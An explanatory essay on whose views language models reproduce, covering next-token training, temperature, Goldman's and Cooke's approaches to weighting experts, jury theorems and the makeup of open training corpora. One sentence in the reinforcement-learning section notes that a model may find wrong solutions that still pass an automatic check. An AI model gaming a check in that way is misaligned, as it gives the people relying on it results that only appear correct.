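# Whose opinion language models copy: volume of text versus weight of expertise

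## How language models learn from text, and what weighing experts would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, which is the source of much of its later output about medicine, history or economics. The writers in that collection disagree. A columnist, a company's press office, a patient on a forum and a specialist who has studied a disease for twenty years may all have written about the same treatment, and the specialist may well have written the least. When someone asks about the treatment, whose view the model repeats depends first on how training works. Judging whether it repeats the right one requires a standard for how much weight each writer should get. Philosophers and risk analysts worked on that problem for human experts long before anyone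 applied it to language models.

### From text to answers

Researchers call the collection of text a corpus. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts one token at a time. In next-token prediction, as described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives the preceding text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Magnet therapy for arthritis is useless," and the model, given everything through "is," gives "useless" a probability of 0.25. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, here −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss on the same text, and moves on to the next token.

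No one has to label the correct answers. Jurafsky and Martin call the next word in the corpus the correct one, but "correct" here means only that a writer put it there. A page that ends the same sentence with "effective" pushes the probabilities the other way by the same rule. The program averages the loss over tokens. This calculation doesn't include the writer's training, the evidence behind the sentence, or the number of other pages that copied it. The probabilities therefore move toward the mix of continuations found in similar contexts in the corpus.

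A model trained only in this way on a large corpus is called a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the relative size of these stages with models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Training time is a crude measure of each stage's influence, though, because post-training directly targets how the model answers people.

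Temperature, a setting applied when the model is used, controls how strongly it favours its most probable answer. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose the finished model gives "effective" a probability of 0.6 and "useless" 0.4. At temperature 1 it picks "effective" 60% of the time. This rises to 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, and near zero the model always gives that answer. A modest lead in probability can therefore produce the same answer every time, and a user who asks ten times and gets "effective" ten times has learned very little about how divided the training text was.

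### Where a checker gives the verdict

Copying from text matters less in fields where something outside the text can correct the result. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the result.

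Rubinstein ran separate checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Rubinstein's readable guide to the argument was still a 265-page working draft that relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. The checks were finished well before the explanation, and their result depended little on anyone's opinion of the proof. Specialists had, however, used their judgment to make sure that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

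Verdicts like this can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields that allow this: mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner. A model trained this way can go beyond what people have written, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone having written the answer before. A known weakness, according to the same guide, is that the model may find wrong solutions that pass the check. Factual questions also fit the list less well, because the check relies on whoever filled the database.

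No program can check the answers to many of the questions on which writers disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that for such tasks, developers train a second model on human preferences or labels to score the answers. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because scoring by program takes few resources, is consistent, and is harder to influence with flattery.

Two papers show what can replace a checker when none is available. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) deals with document search in areas such as financial services, where only a specialist can tell whether a reworded query is good, and specialists don't have time to score as many answers as training needs. It proposes a method for turning a small, fixed amount of their judgment into an automatic score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) deals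 with open-ended writing and uses no new expert judgments. Instead, it trains a scoring model to rank published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models, so the human text itself takes the place of a verdict. It also reports that ready-made AI judges underrate expert writing relative to fluent machine prose, so a model that learned from those judges would learn to write worse.

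In other fields, claims can be tested against outcomes only rarely or after a long delay. It may take decades to learn whether a diet prevents heart disease or a tax reform raised growth, and there is seldom a clean comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Until then, a model has to rely on what people wrote, so a developer who wants good answers has to care whose writing it learns from.

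### Judging experts from outside

A layperson is in a similar position. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how someone who cannot assess a subject could have good reason to trust one specialist over a rival. He defined expertise by truth rather than reputation: an expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, has far fewer false ones than most people, and can apply that knowledge to new questions. The layperson can use five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

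Agreement is the kind of evidence that a corpus seems to offer in large amounts, but additional believers don't always add evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru on the topics in question, yet a thousand of them add nothing to the evidence of the guru's own opinion. Goldman was answering a formal model of consensus by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, from 1981, which gives positive weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess.

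The proof is short. Call the claim H and the first believer X. X's belief is evidence for H to the extent that X is more likely to hold it when H is true than when H is false, and the ratio of those two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. When a second believer, Y, turns up, the ratio gets multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

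If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the multiplier is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether or not X is right. Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, either through a separate experiment or observation or by examining X's reasons critically.

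A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Goldman gives the example that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock objected that we should presume experts' opinions are independent and count them, unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share an influence, directly or through a third party, so independence is a poor default. His reply seems even stronger for text on the web, where reprinting a claim takes almost no effort.

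An expert's interests can be easier to find out about than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with funding from drug companies. But Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. People who don't know a subject can often find out which experts were right by waiting. Only astronomers can predict today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, for example, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Waiting doesn't help someone who needs the answer now, but it does show whose earlier answers were good.

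Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the "classical model" for weighting experts by their track records. Experts state their uncertainty about the quantities under study and about calibration questions from their field whose true answers the analysts know. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two scores. The calibration score measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit what happened. If an expert gives twenty ranges with 90% certainty, about eighteen should contain the true value. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. Together, the two scores determine how much each expert counts in the combined answer.

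*Expert Elicitation* reports 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative combined judgments than weighting them equally. This advantage shrinks when analysts test it on calibration questions they had not used to set the weights, and they disagree about how much of it remains. Perhaps more important here, most of the experts misjudged how much they knew, although analysts had picked them for their expertise. Giving more influence to everything a professor wrote would therefore be a rough approximation at best.

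Goldman's and Cooke's work together suggests defining expert weight as the influence a source would have if influence depended on its competence and independence rather than its volume. A web page can't answer calibration questions, and nobody has measured the competence or independence of most sources in a corpus. In practice, comparing a model against this standard requires stand-ins for expert weight, such as the conclusions of systematic reviews or surveys of specialists.

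### Mentions, support and independent sources

Counting text is much easier than measuring competence, and it can be done in several ways. The simplest is to count mentions, the number of documents that bring up a claim, whether the writer accepts or rejects it. The support ratio is the fraction of documents in favour of the claim among those that take a side. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, computed this ratio for twelve disputed medical claims. They searched corpora for documents in which a claim's two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together, then had a language model sort a sample into support, against and unknown.

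A claim can have many supporting documents even when most documents that take a position oppose it. In Dolma, an open corpus, Jia and colleagues estimate that 46,000 documents support the claim that vaccines cause autism, by far the most for any of the twelve claims. Those are only 31% of the documents that take a position on it, which implies that roughly 100,000 oppose it. The vaccine claim has about 140 times as many supporting documents as magnet therapy for arthritis, which has about 330, but those 330 make up 66% of the documents that take a position on magnet therapy.

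A support ratio still counts documents, while Goldman's argument concerns sources. Suppose a company claims in a press release that its magnetic knee band relieves arthritis, and 500 websites reprint it. Three research groups, working separately and from different trials, each publish a review that finds no benefit. The support ratio in the corpus is then 500 out of 503 mentions, or 99.4%, even though only one independent source supports the claim and three contradict it.

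Suppose, for illustration, that each source, taken alone, is four times as likely to take its position if that position is true as if it is false. The release then multiplies the odds that the knee band works by 4, and the three reviews divide them by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Someone who started at even odds should end up at 16 to 1 against, or about a 6% chance that the band works. Counting the 500 reprints as 500 separate sources would instead make them nearly certain that it works. If the company would have issued its release whether or not the band worked, the release is not evidence either way, and the odds against become 64 to 1.

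Removing duplicates helps with part of this. Ettinger and colleagues built tools to do it across trillions of tokens, and a filter that caught all the reprints would leave one release and three reviews, a support ratio of 25%. The filter would not help if 500 journalists had each rewritten the release, because the texts would differ but rest on the same evidence. Similarly, if the three review groups had all drawn on a single trial, their reviews would share any flaws in it, and counting them as three would overcount the evidence on the other side.

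## Theory: whose answer the training objective reproduces

Next-token prediction has no step for judging whether sources are independent or competent. A few lines of algebra give its exact target for an idealised model with unlimited training text and enough capacity to learn any pattern in it. Real models fall short of that ideal, but training moves them towards the same target.

### What minimises the loss

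Take the context "Magnet therapy for arthritis is" and suppose that 60% of the texts containing it continue with "effective" and 40% with "useless". The model gives "effective" a probability p. The loss is −ln p on each text that has "effective" and −ln(1 − p) on each text that has "useless", so the average is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The average penalty is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6. Assigning 99% probability to the majority answer would raise the average to 1.85, because each dissenting text would incur a penalty of 4.6. The training objective therefore favours matching the split in the texts over always giving the majority answer.

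The general proof is barely longer. Let q(a) be the share of texts in which the token a follows a given context, and p(a) the model's probability for it. The average loss, which researchers call the cross-entropy, splits into two sums over all tokens:

−Σ q(a) ln p(a) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) + Σ q(a) ln [q(a) ÷ p(a)].

The first sum on the right depends only on how much the writers vary, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the text. It is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, setting x = p(a) ÷ q(a) gives Σ q(a) ln [p(a) ÷ q(a)] ≤ Σ p(a) − Σ q(a) ≤ 0. The divergence is zero only when p(a) = q(a) for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the text.

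*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives this result for every context that occurs in the corpus. The total loss is a sum over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs, and a model with unlimited capacity can minimise every term separately. The result also applies to whole answers, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) concludes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability indicates that text is typical, not that it is correct.

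Real models cannot treat every context separately, and most prompts never occurred word for word in the corpus. Training finds the closest approximation that the model's design allows. As Aboulalaâ explains, contexts with similar continuations get similar internal representations, so a pattern learned in one carries over to others. This lets a model answer new questions, but it also makes the frequency weights matter. When capacity is short, an error in a common context adds more to the total loss than the same error in a rare one, and specialist literature contains many rare contexts.

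Models are also likely to get rarely mentioned facts wrong, even if nobody disputes them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data. They proved that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much specialist knowledge does follow patterns, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly, but a model is likely to have similar trouble with a finding that only one paper reports.

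The same work gives some reason to think that base models are fairly close to the ideal in calibration, which Cooke's method also scores in experts. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model should pass a weak test of calibration, because if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training would already have done so. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

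That test used questions with an answer key. On a subject where most of the corpus repeats a mistake, a model that matched the text would be confidently wrong. The proofs in the paper assume error-free training text, and mistaken text is treated separately as a case of "garbage in, garbage out". According to the paper, post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

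### A weighted pool of writers

The proportions in the text come from many writers, and a second piece of algebra separates them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, modelled each training document as the result of two random draws. The first picks a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and the second picks the words given that concept. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) also assumes a hidden context behind each document. If the hidden variable is the source type, s, then the rules of probability give

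P(answer | context) = sum over s of P(s | context) × P(answer | context, s).

The second factor is what writers of type s tend to say when they get to this point. The first is the weight each type receives, and Bayes' rule sets it:

P(s | context) is proportional to P(s) × P(context | s).

Here P(s) is the type's share of the corpus, and P(context | s) is how likely text of that type is to contain something like the prompt. A type's weight is therefore its share of the text that resembles the prompt, which can differ greatly from its share of the whole corpus. If only biochemists write about an obscure enzyme, they get nearly all the weight on questions about it, however small their field. On questions about diet or back pain, they share the weight with everyone else who writes about those topics.

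As a made-up example, suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents on some question: 900 popular pages, 80 forum threads and 20 specialist papers. The chance of giving the right answer is 0.30 for a popular page, 0.40 for a forum thread and 0.95 for a specialist paper. A neutral prompt is equally likely to occur in all three types. A second prompt uses phrasing that is 100 times more likely to occur in specialist papers than in either of the others.

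| Source type | Documents | Chance of being right | Weight, neutral prompt | Weight, specialist phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pages | 900 | 0.30 | 90% | 30% |
| Forums | 80 | 0.40 | 8% | 3% |
| Specialist papers | 20 | 0.95 | 2% | 67% |
| Probability of the right answer | | | 0.32 | 0.74 |

With the neutral prompt, the probability of the right answer is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.32. With the same model and corpus, the specialist phrasing makes the 20 papers count as much as 2,000 would, and the probability rises to 0.74.

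If there are only two possible answers, a model at a temperature near zero gets the question wrong every time with the first prompt and right every time with the second. The switch happens when the phrasing is about 21 times more likely to appear in specialist papers. Going from 20 times to 22 times raises the probability of the right answer only from 0.49 to 0.51, but the model goes from always wrong to always right. Two users who word a question slightly differently could therefore get opposite answers, and each would get the same answer every time they asked.

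Evidence about the source also builds up over a long prompt. Xie and colleagues show that, as a prompt gives more examples of the same kind, the weight of every competing concept shrinks exponentially, provided that the right concept is distinct enough from the rest. In the example here, suppose each sentence of the prompt is three times likelier in specialist text, and that the sentences are independent given the source type. Three sentences then multiply the odds of a specialist source by 27, enough to change the answer. A bare one-line question gives much less evidence, so the answer depends mostly on each source's share of the corpus.

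The formula assumes an exact fit to the training text, as Xie and colleagues do in their theory, and real sources don't fall into three tidy types. I expect these simplifications to affect the numbers more than the direction of the effect. Perhaps more importantly, the weights measure who probably wrote the text and contain no term for competence, unlike the weights that Cooke's method gives to experts. They also contain no term for independence, so the 500 reprints of the knee-band press release would count as 500 documents.

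### When the pool beats its best member

On any single question, a weighted average of writers cannot be more accurate than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this for a whole test. They assumed that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question, so the trained model is the plain average of the experts. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

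Lowering the temperature removes this limit. Near zero, the model always gives the answer with the most total probability across the experts, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model scores higher than the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the winner of this vote does.

The vote can succeed even when very few of the voters know the answer. One proof covers experts who each know a different part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere. Suppose ten experts face a question with 20 possible answers, and only one of them knows the right one. The right answer gets 0.1 of the vote from that expert and 0.045 from the other nine, for a total of 0.145. Each wrong answer gets only 0.045 because the mistakes are spread over 19 answers.

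Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where rating systems measure skill well. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small models to predict the text of the moves, without giving the models the rules or the players' ratings. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cut-off. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model with a cut-off of 1500 didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

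Lower temperature helped mostly by preventing blunders in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. The variety of moves in their data fell as the cut-off rose, which is consistent with this explanation. But they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, mainly in openings and endgames, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. They also say that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

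The same result is also possible without lowering the temperature. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that every expert is equally likely to address every question. They proved that the average of two experts can beat both only if each expert tends to write more on the questions they answer better than the other does.

A doctor might be right 90% of the time on medicine and 30% on law, and a lawyer the reverse. On a test that is half medicine and half law, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model's probability of the right answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84, in both fields. If each writes half the text in both fields, it drops to 0.60, and if each writes 90% of the text in the other's field, it drops to 0.36.

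Abreu and colleagues tested both routes with invented facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an open database, replaced the names with fictional ones, and had simulated experts write paragraphs that mixed true facts with false ones. In the voting experiment, each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

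In the specialisation experiment, experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and a setting between 0.8 and 1 controlled how closely they kept to what they knew. At 0.8, an expert who knew nothing about a topic wrote about it a fifth as often as one who knew it thoroughly, and at 1 they never wrote about it. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely they kept to their own subjects.

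Writers on the web are probably less restrained, at least on popular subjects. In the earlier example, the least reliable type of source produced 45 times as many documents as the most reliable. Specialisation should therefore help most with technical questions that outsiders ignore, and least with health, politics or money.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts from different experts' specialities. The model got 34% of these right, against 20% for a simple method based on which names occur together. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%. A model can thus combine what different specialists wrote, although the specialists in this experiment wrote only true facts.

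### Scattered errors and shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority voting in a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each member is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, when each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

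The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each member is usually wrong. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 members is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only about 2%. The popular pages in the earlier example were right with probability 0.30, so collecting more of them would make a low-temperature model more likely to give the wrong answer.

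With more than two options, the right answer doesn't need half the votes to win. In that example, the neutral prompt gave the right answer a probability of 0.32 and left 0.68 for errors. If the errors were split evenly among five wrong answers, each would get about 0.14, and the model at zero temperature would be right every time. If all the writers who were wrong had made the same mistake, that answer would get the full 0.68, and the model would be wrong every time.

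Some errors scatter, as when people misremember a date in different ways or weak chess players blunder in different positions. But the belief that vaccines cause autism is one specific claim that people pass on to each other, so everyone who holds it supports the same answer. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that voting then doesn't reliably give better answers.

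A majority vote can be wrong even when few writers copy. Suppose each writer would be right 60% of the time alone, but some repeat a prominent source instead. When that source is wrong, only the writers who didn't copy can be right, and 60% of them are. If one in six writers copies, exactly half of all writers are right. If more copy, a majority vote among many writers almost always repeats the source's mistake, even if most writers still think for themselves.

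Writers who never copy each other can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. Jurors in a trial, like the members of many expert panels, share one body of evidence, which comes between the truth and their votes.

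Suppose the evidence on some question points to the right answer with probability 0.7, and each writer reads it correctly with probability 0.8. A single writer is then right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A majority of 101 writers will almost always read the evidence correctly, but will still be right only 70% of the time. Adding a million more writers would not raise that figure, but a new study might.

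In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. In the example, the writers' mistakes are independent once the questions are separated by whether the evidence is sound or misleading, but each writer is then right 80% of the time when it is sound and only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the idea of infallible huge groups rests on unjustified premises.

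The same limit applies to specialists who all rely on one flawed trial, although they are more likely than popular writers to look for the flaw.

### Predicting an expert and answering like one

A model trained on human text may be able to learn more than its writers knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. A web page might list large numbers followed by their two prime factors. Its author could have started with the primes and multiplied them, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, whereas a predictor has to work it out in advance.

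Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes, arguing that predicting which error a person will make may take more understanding than making it. An actress who plays that person convincingly will reproduce the errors without being as error-prone herself.

Commenters objected that the post moves from a claim about the training task to a claim about the trained model. A task can reward abilities that no actual model acquires. Some also disputed the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", since human pursuits have no upper limit either. Yudkowsky endorsed the more modest reading that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That reading seems right, and the results-section example supports it. One commenter added that the question no longer matters in practice, because developers have stopped training models on prediction alone.

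The argument implies that when text records an outcome, such as an experimental result or the biopsy at the end of a case report, the training objective rewards the model for predicting what actually happened, whatever most writers believe. It also implies that the objective rewards matching the writer's opinion when the text records an opinion.

The earlier example shows how strong the second incentive is. A model that recognised specialist papers and gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 there would have an average loss of 0.20 on those answers. A model that ignored the source and gave 0.32 everywhere would have a loss of 1.10 on them. So the objective rewards learning what specialists think, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. But the papers are only 2% of the documents, so the gain averaged over the whole set is about 0.02. A model with limited capacity might get a larger reduction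 in loss by learning something else.

Even a perfect predictor would give the right answer a probability of only 0.32 after the neutral prompt. Although it would have learned the specialists' view completely, it would still output the common one, because a popular page is the most likely continuation. Greater ability doesn't fix this and could make the model better at reproducing popular errors. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress whose part is determined by the prompt.

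In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that a model infers what kind of writer would produce the text so far and continues accordingly, rather than giving the most frequent statement. They used Alpaca, a small assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

The first experiment trained a simple classifier on Alpaca's internal activity while the model processed a question, before it had produced any of the answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. This result suggests that something in the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption, already pushes the model towards one kind of answer.

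In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to about 650 of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Training on false answers to the same questions lowered it to 10%. Human judges saw the same pattern at lower levels, with a rise from 32% to 58%. Further training on ordinary question-and-answer data didn't help. The extra training had probably made the model use answers it could already have given, since a model can't learn about the climate from being taught that blood type doesn't affect personality.

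Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to say "no" more often, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a gain within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%. The evidence that a model can switch to a less truthful kind of writer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can switch to a more truthful one.

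Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic from simulated writers, some of whom used false rules. The models extended a writer's truthfulness to new operations only when the truthful writers formed a recognisable group that was reliable across many operations. When each writer was truthful about different operations, the models had no such group to learn. So a prompt can favour careful writers on the web only to the extent that their text differs recognisably from everyone else's.

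## Counting the text: who wrote what models are trained on

The influence of a type of source on a model's answers starts with its share of the training text. Anyone can count that share if the developer publishes the training data, but the companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) notes that these companies withhold most details of how they build their models, and that even developers who release a model often describe its data only vaguely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes much the same situation.

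The open corpora are therefore the best available evidence, and probably a reasonable guide to the rest. Soldaini and colleagues chose Dolma's sources to match the recipes of earlier models, as far as those were known. But they left out Books3, a collection of books used to train LLaMA, because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits. A company that took that legal risk, or paid publishers for access, could have a larger share of books and journals in its training data than any open corpus has.

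### Shares of the whole corpus

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, almost all in English, and drew from it a mix of 5.93 trillion for the main stage of training.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Share of pool | Mix (billion tokens) | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 87.4% | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 10.4% | 805 | 13.6% |
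| Computer code | 137 | 1.5% | 409 | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 | 0.4% | 152 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21 | 0.2% | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 0.04% | 2.5 | 0.04% |

Academic PDFs make up a larger share of the mix than of the pool, but only by about three percentage points. Their share rose because their token count fell by only 17%, while web text shrank by 45%. Papers from arXiv, a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, nearly quadrupled their share from a very low base. The crawler that collected the PDFs started from academic sites and paper repositories, so they probably include course handouts and administrative reports as well as research.

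The academic share is much smaller when counted in documents instead of tokens. An average PDF in the pool has about 9,600 tokens and an average web page about 840, so PDFs make up 10.4% of the tokens but only 1% of the documents. Models are trained on tokens, which is a reason to use the larger figure. But a long trial report may state its conclusion about a treatment only three or four times, while a short web page may state its conclusion twice. For a question like whether magnet therapy works, the effective academic share is probably between the two figures.

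Web pages also dominate other published corpora. They supply 81% of Dolma's tokens and roughly 80% of the 450 billion in *OPEN-1B* (2026), and they are the largest source in both training stages of *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and search. Dolma had more text from the discussion site Reddit (89 billion tokens) than from research papers (70 billion). Olmo 3, from the same institute, has more than ten times as much academic text as Dolma and no separate Reddit source in its main mix, so these proportions can change a lot within two years.

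Some of the text now has no human author. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a 22-trillion-token corpus in which about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic. Other language models wrote most of that synthetic text, much of it worked solutions in mathematics and programming. The team didn't check most of it for correctness. They argue that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that the few bad steps are ordinary noise. This is a good argument about scattered errors, but it is weaker if the model that wrote the solutions makes the same mistake every time, because that mistake then recurs across the corpus. It is also hard to trace such text back to its human sources, because GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which wrote much of it, have no public training corpus.

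Ettinger and colleagues saved synthetic text for a shorter second stage, where it makes up about 58 billion of 100 billion tokens. That stage includes 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers made from Reddit, slightly more than the 5 billion from academic PDFs.

### Inside the web pages

The largest row in the table above says very little about who wrote the text. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a 200-billion-token corpus of cleaned web text by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They had a large language model label about 100,000 pages, trained a small model to imitate the labels, and ran the small model over the whole corpus. On pages where the large model had been confident, the small one gave the same format 92% of the time and the same topic 94% of the time. These are some of the formats:

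| Format | Share of web text |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| Essays and other professional nonfiction | 6.6% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% |
| Organisations' own news and press releases | 3.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
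| Technical documentation | 0.6% |

Personal blogs contribute more than eight times as much text as academic writing, which contributes only slightly more than spam. By topic, health accounts for 6.5% of the text and science and technology for 4.1%, both less than entertainment (8.1%) and politics (7.9%).

Format is only a rough proxy for expertise, because a cardiologist's blog counts as a personal blog and a student's thesis counts as academic writing. A manufacturer's product page might give the most accurate dimensions of a pump but the least reliable account of its health benefits.

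If these shares hold for Olmo 3's web pages, personal blogs would supply roughly 17% of all tokens in the mix, and academic text from PDFs, arXiv and the web together would supply about the same. The real academic figure is probably higher, because Olmo 3's developers favoured science topics when choosing web pages, and both quality filters that Wettig and colleagues examined raise the share of academic writing. Specialists therefore write a substantial minority of the text in a corpus like this one, but other people write far more of it.

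### Copies

Raw web data contains many copies, and developers remove most of them. Ettinger and colleagues began this step with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as the same article with a different header and footer, left 9.8 billion. They then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words of English, and ended with 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the original number.

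The three-quarters figure overstates how much of the web is reprinted, because the data came from 104 separate crawls, which often collected the same page again. The figures for near-copies are more informative. Filtering them out removed 23% of the remaining web documents but only 2.3% of the academic PDFs. The two filters had somewhat different settings, but a tenfold gap suggests that near-copying is much more common on the open web and that removing copies raises the academic share.

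Many copies can still get through. The developers ran the near-copy filter separately on 32 parts of the data and the passage filter on 57. If documents fall into these parts at random, the first filter would reduce 500 near-copies of the knee-band press release to about 32, and the second would reduce those to about 25. The support ratio against the three independent reviews would still be 89%, compared with 25% under a perfect filter.

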